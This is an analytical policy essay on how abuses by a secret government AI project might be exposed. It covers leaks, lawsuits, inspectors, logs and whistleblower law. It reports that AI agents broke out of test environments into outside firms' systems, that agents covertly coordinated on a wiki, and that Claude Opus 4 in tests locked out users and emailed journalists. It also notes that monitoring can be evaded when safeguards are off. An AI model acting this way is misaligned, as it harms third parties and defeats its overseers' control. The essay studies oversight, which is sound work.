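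Anthropic wanted to forbid using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company lost in court on 25 September. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified systems to other companies' models, an official told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

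A government-run AI project is still only a proposal. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what such a project would need and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

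When the military uses a company's model, some of the people who understand the model work outside the government and could raise an alarm. In a government-run project, nearly everyone who understood the model would be subject to the same secrecy rules.

### Documents an outsider could understand

Copied files expose a program only if outsiders can understand them. Outsiders could understand the court order Snowden leaked, but at first they couldn't understand the COINTELPRO routing slip.

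A model's weights would be the most closely guarded file in an AI effort, but they would make poor evidence. They are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a reporter could not tell from them what its makers had trained it to do. Publishing them would also hand the model to every foreign government, which would fail Rahul Sagar's test that a disclosure should reveal no more than necessary. But people direct AI systems largely in ordinary English, through written instructions, contracts and test reports. A newspaper could easily explain an instruction for a model to list the organisers of a protest.

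*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a Pentagon contract document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Readers could understand that without an expert, but the public still does not know whether the wording took effect. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the document was a draft and that the signed contract did not contain the phrase. A government lawyer had confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

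Taking such files would probably be harder than it was in 1971 or 2013. A project would have to protect its weights from foreign spies, and the controls that stop spies would also catch some employees taking files. Those controls would work less well against someone who photographed or remembered a single page.

### When AI systems replace the staff

Past programs had many potential witnesses because jobs such as watching protests and reading telegrams required many people. People who did such work, or worked near it, supplied important evidence about the Army's files, the CIA's spying on the anti-war movement, the CISPES investigation, the warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's prisons.

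AI systems could do much of the reading, listening and filing. In David Grimes's model of leaks, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of people who know, so using AI to cut a program's insiders from 1,000 to 50 would cut its risk by about 95 per cent. With the highest of his three estimates of how readily people talk, the five-year risk would fall from 71 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The real fall might be smaller, because each remaining person could know much more. An Army agent at one demonstration saw only that demonstration, but an engineer who maintained an AI system that processed every report could see the whole program and search its records in minutes. However, officials can choose 50 people for their loyalty more easily than 1,000, and leak investigators would have fewer suspects to check. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and cancelled security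 clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet.

Replacing staff with AI also removes people who might object, as junior CIA employees did while the agency's program on the anti-war movement was running. A commercial model sometimes declines a request, and a refusal could be a weak warning to an auditor who saw it. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the language about minimal refusals, so it had at least considered asking for a model that would rarely give that warning.

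None of this has gone very far on the military's unclassified systems. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official complained to Vincent in September that the portal's users could not build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

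Building new models still requires people who understand them deeply. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams to be the first to know of any danger, since they work with the models directly. As long as those teams are human and fairly large, a classified project would include some well-informed potential whistleblowers. That may not last, because AI is already speeding up AI research.

AI systems can also expose a program by accident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, where they appear to have coordinated with one another. Outside researchers found the edits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). OpenAI had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*), and MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after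 report exposed another incident*, credits Reuters with revealing it.

The edits were on a public page, so the researchers didn't need a leaker to find them. Agents on a classified network with no connection to the internet would leave traces that only cleared staff could see. The incident is therefore better evidence that developers can lose track of their agents than that outsiders will notice when this happens.

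### Who could sue

People wrongly flagged as suspects by an AI system would usually not know it, so their lawsuits would fail for the same reason many earlier ones did. Criminal defendants would do somewhat better, because prosecutors have to search the government's files on their behalf. But that protection depends on prosecutors recognising and admitting AI's role. If a model suggested a name and agents then gathered ordinary evidence, prosecutors might decide they had nothing to disclose. Prosecutors told no defendant about Section 702 surveillance for five years.

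Companies are a newer kind of litigant. Anthropic knew exactly what the Pentagon had demanded and could show that being excluded had hurt it. It lost by two votes to one, but the opinion put the dates, the disputed terms and the government's reasons on the public record. Few victims of secret surveillance have been able to get so much disclosed through a single case. But the suit was about the contract, not what the military had done with Claude. A government-run project would have fewer outside companies with both a reason to sue and enough knowledge to do it.

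Records requests have also produced results. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported in September that The Intercept had sued under FOIA and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with all four companies. OpenAI's was the only contract in the set that covered work on classified networks, and the government had not yet produced the others. The Intercept could describe what it wanted because the Pentagon had announced the deals. Carl Stern needed the word COINTELPRO before he could ask for records, and someone looking into an unannounced AI project would need a similar clue. Contracts also show only what the parties intended, which may be quite different from what officials later did.

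### Inspectors with access and a lead

Britt Snider's early investigation of the NSA failed because he did not know what to ask. Inspectors general and congressional staff would face the same difficulty with AI and would also need unusual technical skill. The best recent evidence of what they could achieve comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

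The public statement was technically defensible, but it understated the acceleration. The understatement mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for such progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

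Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Like Glenn Fine's review of national security letters, it succeeded because a small expert team could compare an official account with the files behind it. METR also knew which number to check because Anthropic had published a threshold, which a classified effort might not do.

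Anthropic invited this scrutiny and kept some control over the results. It could remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up rival developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could at least disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An inspector of a classified program might not be free to reveal even that much.

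METR's earlier reviews show that skill matters as well as access. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. An inspector without training in the field could have missed these flaws. A shorter review in October relied entirely on the company's internal report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review's text and did neither.

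Government inspectors, unlike METR, have a legal right to the files, but they may not be able to use that right well. The intelligence community's inspector general cannot open most agencies' records directly, and inspectors' offices have been losing staff. To hire AI specialists, they would have to compete with the companies that build the models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends that Congress follow METR's findings with a subpoena. The 1976 telegraph inquiry suggests that a subpoena would work better on a company than on an agency, since two of the companies produced records while every government witness refused to testify. Moving AI development into the government would therefore weaken the subpoena, one of the congressional committees' more useful powers.

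### Logs that somebody has to read

Compliance systems may gain the most from AI. An operator can store every instruction an AI system receives and every step it takes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. This reasoning may not fully explain what a model did, but the auditors who checked the FBI's searches had far less information, often only a search term and a reason picked from a menu.

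Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why storing the records is not enough. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own past security tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach 2026).

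Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. One had reached a live database. Another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) dates the incidents back to April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, and the company found it within about a week of looking. The review missed a fourth case, which *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in September.

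A rival's announcement prompted that search, just as disclosures at Daniel Ellsberg's trial prompted the CIA to compile the Family Jewels. Compartmentation would make this happen less often, because the managers of one classified program might never hear what went wrong in another.

Monitoring also works only where someone has installed it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe, but the models were running in a test environment with certain safeguards switched off. The FBI's unlogged filter function left a similar gap. In both cases, the records looked complete to anyone who did not know what they omitted.

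Logs of classified work would belong to the agency that did it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of how the company's own staff use its models, and controls that block some actions. A company can't monitor use on a customer's classified network this way unless the customer allows it. An agency that wanted to hide something could also delete the logs, just as CIA officers destroyed 92 interrogation tapes.

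Auditors need a rule to check the logs against, and "any lawful use" is a poor one because it lets government lawyers decide what is lawful. Their interpretation of the Patriot Act supported the bulk collection of telephone records for seven years before the public could read their reasoning. Anthropic's proposed ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have given auditors a more definite rule, though borderline cases would still be open to dispute.

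### Setting the delays against the pace of progress

Recent AI incidents became public far sooner than the intelligence abuses did.

| Conduct | Who told the public | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Under 1 month |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | 3 to 4 months |
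| Anthropic's report understates its acceleration | METR | 2 to 3 months |

None of these incidents involved an intelligence program, so none counts as an abuse in the sense used in this history. They also happened under conditions that favour exposure. Three of the four incidents affected other people's computers, and Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself if OpenAI had not. The companies could also admit what had happened without breaking a secrecy law. Even so, OpenAI did not volunteer the wiki incident, which had no large corporate victim. For a classified effort, disclosure after a few months is probably close to the best anyone could expect.

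The sixteen intelligence programs took a median of five and a half years to come to light. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, Anthropic would make as much progress in five and a half years as it would have made in eleven at the earlier rate. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, in which case the eleven years would become about seven or more than sixteen.

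This is a crude projection from one company, but even at the low end, the agency would have replaced the model involved several times by the time the public learned of an abuse, and any new rules might fit a system it no longer used. COINTELPRO's exposure after 17 years still led to useful limits, because the FBI went on opening letters and running informants in much the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that some dangers could arise while a model is still in training, and that losing control of a system more intelligent than people would be irreversible. A channel that takes several years to work offers no protection against that.

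### The case that AI is easier to oversee

AI development should arguably be easier to watch than espionage, because training a frontier model takes an enormous computing site and few companies can do it. An overseer could count the chips, track the spending and ask about each large training run before it started, whereas Congress had no comparable warning before the CIA began opening mail. The government tried a version of this oversight in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report plans for any model whose training would take more than 10^26 calculations. President Trump reversed the order in January 2025.

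This would help most to establish whether a secret project exists and how large it is. It would also support the routine inspection that McCubbins and Schwartz thought wasteful, because inspectors would have only a handful of places to visit and might be able to examine every large training run rather than a sample.

But people can know where a program operates without knowing what it does. SHAMROCK depended on only three companies, and Congress's auditors worked inside the NSA, yet the program stayed hidden. The small number of companies helped investigators a great deal in 1975, but only once they knew there was something to ask about.

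The argument is weakest for misuse of a model that already exists. Suppose an agency runs a model to sort foreign intelligence reports, and an official adds a paragraph telling it to flag Americans who criticise the president. The agency would need no new building or chips, and its electricity use would hardly change. It may not need any new staff either, whereas COINTELPRO needed agents to write and send letters.

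The only sources of evidence that anything had changed would be the instruction, the model's output and the people who saw either. An inspector with a right to read the logs could find the instruction in an afternoon if the agency had kept it and the inspector had a reason to look. If no inspector had that right, the public would depend on one of a few insiders to disclose it.

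## Proposals for oversight of a classified AI effort

Most proposals for overseeing advanced AI deal with private companies, or with models that their makers cannot control. In most of the abuses in this history, officials used tools that worked as intended, but for illegal or improper ends. Even a sensible AI proposal may therefore do little against a secret program like COINTELPRO or SHAMROCK.

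### A design for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a detailed plan for a government-run project. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount or a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Companies have used similar triggers. OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at a sixfold one.

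Regular reports would spare overseers Britt Snider's problem in 1975 of not knowing what to ask. But these triggers depend on how capable a model is, so none would apply when an official gave an existing model a new job, such as listing people who criticise the president. The plan would need another trigger for that, perhaps any new use of a model on Americans' communications.

The reports would also have to be true. Several NSA officials swore to the surveillance court that the agency was following the rules on telephone records when it was not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) discusses how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. Among other measures, it suggests collecting signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions. Compartmentation would defeat this in a secret agency, because employees could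 honestly state that the agency was following the rules if they had never heard of the program that was breaking them.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for staff who think the project is taking a dangerous course. A panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to decide the dispute. The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal the decision.

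This might have helped the junior CIA staff who objected to the agency's program on the anti-war movement. Richard Helms, the director, answered them in a conference room, where they had to face him in person and nobody else judged whether he was right. It would have helped much less with COINTELPRO, since J. Edgar Hoover ran the program and would presumably have controlled the panel. In a very small program, an objection might also reveal who made it.

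The plan's most powerful body is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it binding authority over large new training runs and some internal uses of finished models. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority. Existing boards are often weaker. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a partial model, can inspect nuclear weapons plants and require the Energy Department to answer its recommendations, but the department may reject them.

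Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. That worry is reasonable, but a board limited in this way could halt a dangerous training run and might have no say over the use of a technically safe model to read Americans' messages. The board's independence is also doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that its members be appointed much as presidents appoint nuclear regulators, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026 a president could probably dismiss any who voted against the president's wishes.

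An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own safety rules. It could be a special inspector general's office, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. This proposal has the best historical support of any in the plan, because Glenn Fine's small team found violations in the FBI's files that the bureau had missed. Its head would need protection from dismissal, which other inspectors general have lately lacked.

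The plan's clearest security risk is a rule that would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could fake a safety concern, and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. This requirement would limit the damage from one false alarm, but not from a series of them.

### A whistleblower office

Beri and Baker recommend a central office to receive and investigate reports of wrongdoing across the AI industry. It would pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does, which pays 10 to 30 per cent. The share might need to be higher in AI, where whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers. But it should stay below the full penalty, or an employer and a whistleblower could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

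The office would also accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a website, and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. Beri and Baker stress that it would need enough staff, because people stop reporting if nothing happens after they do. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people. Critics consider its team of 30 to 50 far too small.

Much of this does not transfer to secret work. Congress would have to fund fixed awards, because there would usually be no penalty money to share. A public website could not lawfully accept classified material. A site on a classified network could, but the agency running the network might be able to see who used it.

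The recommendation most worth borrowing is an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. An employee in a secret program cannot show the evidence to an ordinary lawyer, and colleagues may not know that the program exists. Advisers who have the right clearances but work outside the agency could help. Captain Christopher Pyle and the naval reservist James Bamford might have used such a service, since each had seen something troubling and had to work out for himself how to reach Congress.

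An office that waits for reports would probably have missed SHAMROCK. Only the NSA's director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for the program, and nobody at the agency is known to have complained about it. The office would also tempt foreign spies, since its files would hold secrets from many programs and the names of unhappy employees.

### What US law covers in December 2026

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, excludes the main intelligence agencies. A 2014 law bars those agencies from retaliating against employees who lawfully report wrongdoing to a superior, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Congress extended it to contractors in 2018. These rules cover classified work, but an employee who suffers retaliation generally cannot sue. Instead, an inspector general investigates, and the head of the agency usually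 decides on the remedy.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2013, which Hastings-Woodhouse would build on, protects government contractors who report wrongdoing, but not those working for the intelligence agencies. The protection for an AI project's engineers would therefore depend on which part of the government ran it, and officials could choose the part with the weaker rules.

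The 2013 law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect more honest warnings, but in a classified project it would also protect more disclosures that turned out to be mistaken.

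AI companies present a related problem, because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but some of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI.

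The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would partly close this gap. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law involving AI, weak security that could let someone steal an advanced system, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred, and they could report it to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. If the employer retaliated, they could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights.

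The bill never mentions classified information, and it protects only a "lawful act". It would protect an engineer at a company with a secret contract who raised a concern with a cleared manager, but probably not if the engineer took the same concern to an uncleared regulator. The bill also does not name the government as an employer, so it is doubtful that it would cover a federal project's own staff. AIWI, which broadly supports the bill, says the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models, who are among the people best placed to notice a problem.

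The bill had not moved since its referral to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. California already has a law with protections for AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. In any case, a state law could do little for employees of a secret federal project.

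### Government evaluators inside companies

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. A discussion draft that followed within about two weeks would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

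Permanent inspectors have a precedent in nuclear power. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The intelligence precedent is less encouraging, because Congress's resident auditors at the NSA, who were looking mainly at money, missed SHAMROCK. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might miss similar abuses, since their main job would be to check whether a model was dangerous.

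Evaluators could still catch some preparations for abuse. If a company trained a version of a model that seldom refused requests, an evaluator who tested it would probably notice. But evaluators could no longer examine the model once it moved to a classified network, where officials would write the instructions that mattered. The sponsors' announcement is about frontier companies and does not mention government projects. If the law did cover such a project, the evaluators would work for the Commerce Department, and so for the same president as the officials they were checking.

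Resident evaluators would also add some security risk, since each would be another person with access to unreleased models. The added risk seems modest if they have clearances, given how many of a company's own staff already have such access.

Delay is a bigger obstacle. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Congress has also been slow to bring AI bills to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

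The executive branch has moved faster. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay may be less independent than government evaluators, but they could start much sooner.

### AI systems that refuse or report

One way to make up for losing human staff who might object is to design the AI to object. A model could refuse an unlawful order, as American soldiers are already legally expected to do when an order is plainly illegal. It could also report the order. Refusing and reporting have different risks, so a government could reasonably want one without the other.

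Some of the historical orders were flagrant enough that a model could have recognised them as abuses. The FBI, for example, planned to use an anonymous letter to turn a Chicago gang against the Black Panthers. If a model had declined to write the letter, an agent could still have written it by hand. But refusals would slow a large program and force officials to involve more people, each of whom could become a witness.

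A model would be less useful against abuses that lawyers or judges had approved, such as the CIA's interrogation methods and the bulk collection of telephone records. If it deferred to them, it would have cooperated with both programs. Overruling the judges on the telephone records would have been right, according to a later court, but few people would want software to overrule judges as a general practice.

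False alarms are a serious problem because abusive orders are likely to be a tiny share of the total. Suppose a model handles ten million instructions, 100 of them abusive, and flags 99 per cent of the abusive ones and one in a thousand of the rest. It would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 99, or about 1 per cent, would be genuine. The error rate could be higher in intelligence work, because lawful spying involves deception and theft, and compartmentation might hide from the model the document that made an operation legal. Inspectors could not treat each alarm as a scandal, but they could still learn something from a sample of them, as Fine did from 77 files.

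People could also manipulate the model. A hostile intelligence service might plant forged documents to make it refuse to work during a crisis. An official who wanted to misuse it could split a task into harmless-looking parts or claim that a court had approved the work. The agency could also retrain the model to stop objecting, which is one reason the Pentagon's interest in "minimal refusal rates" matters.

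The hardest question about reporting is who should receive the report. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 saw invented evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and was told to take initiative. The model often locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such actions could go wrong if a model had misleading information. On a classified network, an email to a journalist would be a leak, and the evidence behind it might be forged. A report to the program's manager would avoid a leak, but it would be useless in a case like COINTELPRO, where the FBI's own leaders directed the abuses.

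A compromise would be to send very short reports to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Scher describes a similar idea for checking research code, in which an AI reviewer tells inspectors only whether the code breaks a rule. He adds that somebody would have to confirm that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewer, and that the reviewer was not sabotaging the checks. Even a short message needs a connection out of the program, which a spy could try to exploit.

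For now, it seems safer for a model to refuse an order and record the refusal where the agency cannot delete it than to contact anyone. But a mistaken refusal could hold up a lawful operation, so officials would need a way to override it. An inspector could then concentrate on the overrides, which would probably be far fewer than the refusals.

### How much secrecy to give up

Some people propose keeping secrets inside the government and strengthening internal channels for complaints. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, wants stronger powers for his office, and most of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also relies on internal channels. A complaint that stays among cleared people reveals nothing to foreign governments, and internal channels have sometimes worked well. Scher cites James Schlesinger's 1973 order, which produced the Family Jewels file, as a precedent for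 other leaders. But Schlesinger was a new director with little to fear from the CIA's past. Internal channels also create a security risk, because auditors need access to many compartments, and a spy among the auditors could take more than a spy in any one program.

Others think internal channels fail unless officials believe the matter could become public. Across the sixteen programs, publicity prompted far more of the changes than formal oversight did. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar argument about companies in a September letter to Senate leaders, which said that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow and called for mandatory, independent audits.

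Publicly exposing wrongdoing in classified work can do much more damage than exposing it at a company. One person may decide what is safe to reveal, foreign governments can read whatever is published, and nobody can take back a training method that helps a rival catch up. A less harmful approach would let an overseer publish a short finding that a program had broken the law, without describing how the program worked. Officials might take internal complaints more seriously if they expected the Senate Intelligence Committee to release secrets, a power it already claims to have.

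A third group of proposals would classify less. The government could disclose that a project exists, what rules it follows and how its lawyers interpret the law, while keeping model weights and technical methods secret. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests that a team within the project developing ways to verify international AI agreements could work outside the secret core, with lighter clearances, because its work would be less sensitive.

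Publishing legal interpretations would have mattered greatly for the telephone records, because Congress and the courts could have argued over the government's reading of the Patriot Act in 2006, seven years earlier than they did. Publishing them would not have exposed COINTELPRO, which relied on no public legal theory. Less classification would also let rivals learn how large an American project was and how fast it was moving, which might push them to speed up. Published limits on surveillance could show foreign agents which methods of communication were safer.

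The choice between internal and outside reporting depends partly on who is likely to commit the abuse. If the main danger is careless or overzealous staff, as with the FBI's exigent letters, their superiors have good reason to act on an internal report, and going outside adds risk for little benefit. If the director or the president wants the program, an internal report goes to people who already know about it. The choice also depends on how much harm disclosure would do, which is uncertain, and most of the evidence about it is classified.
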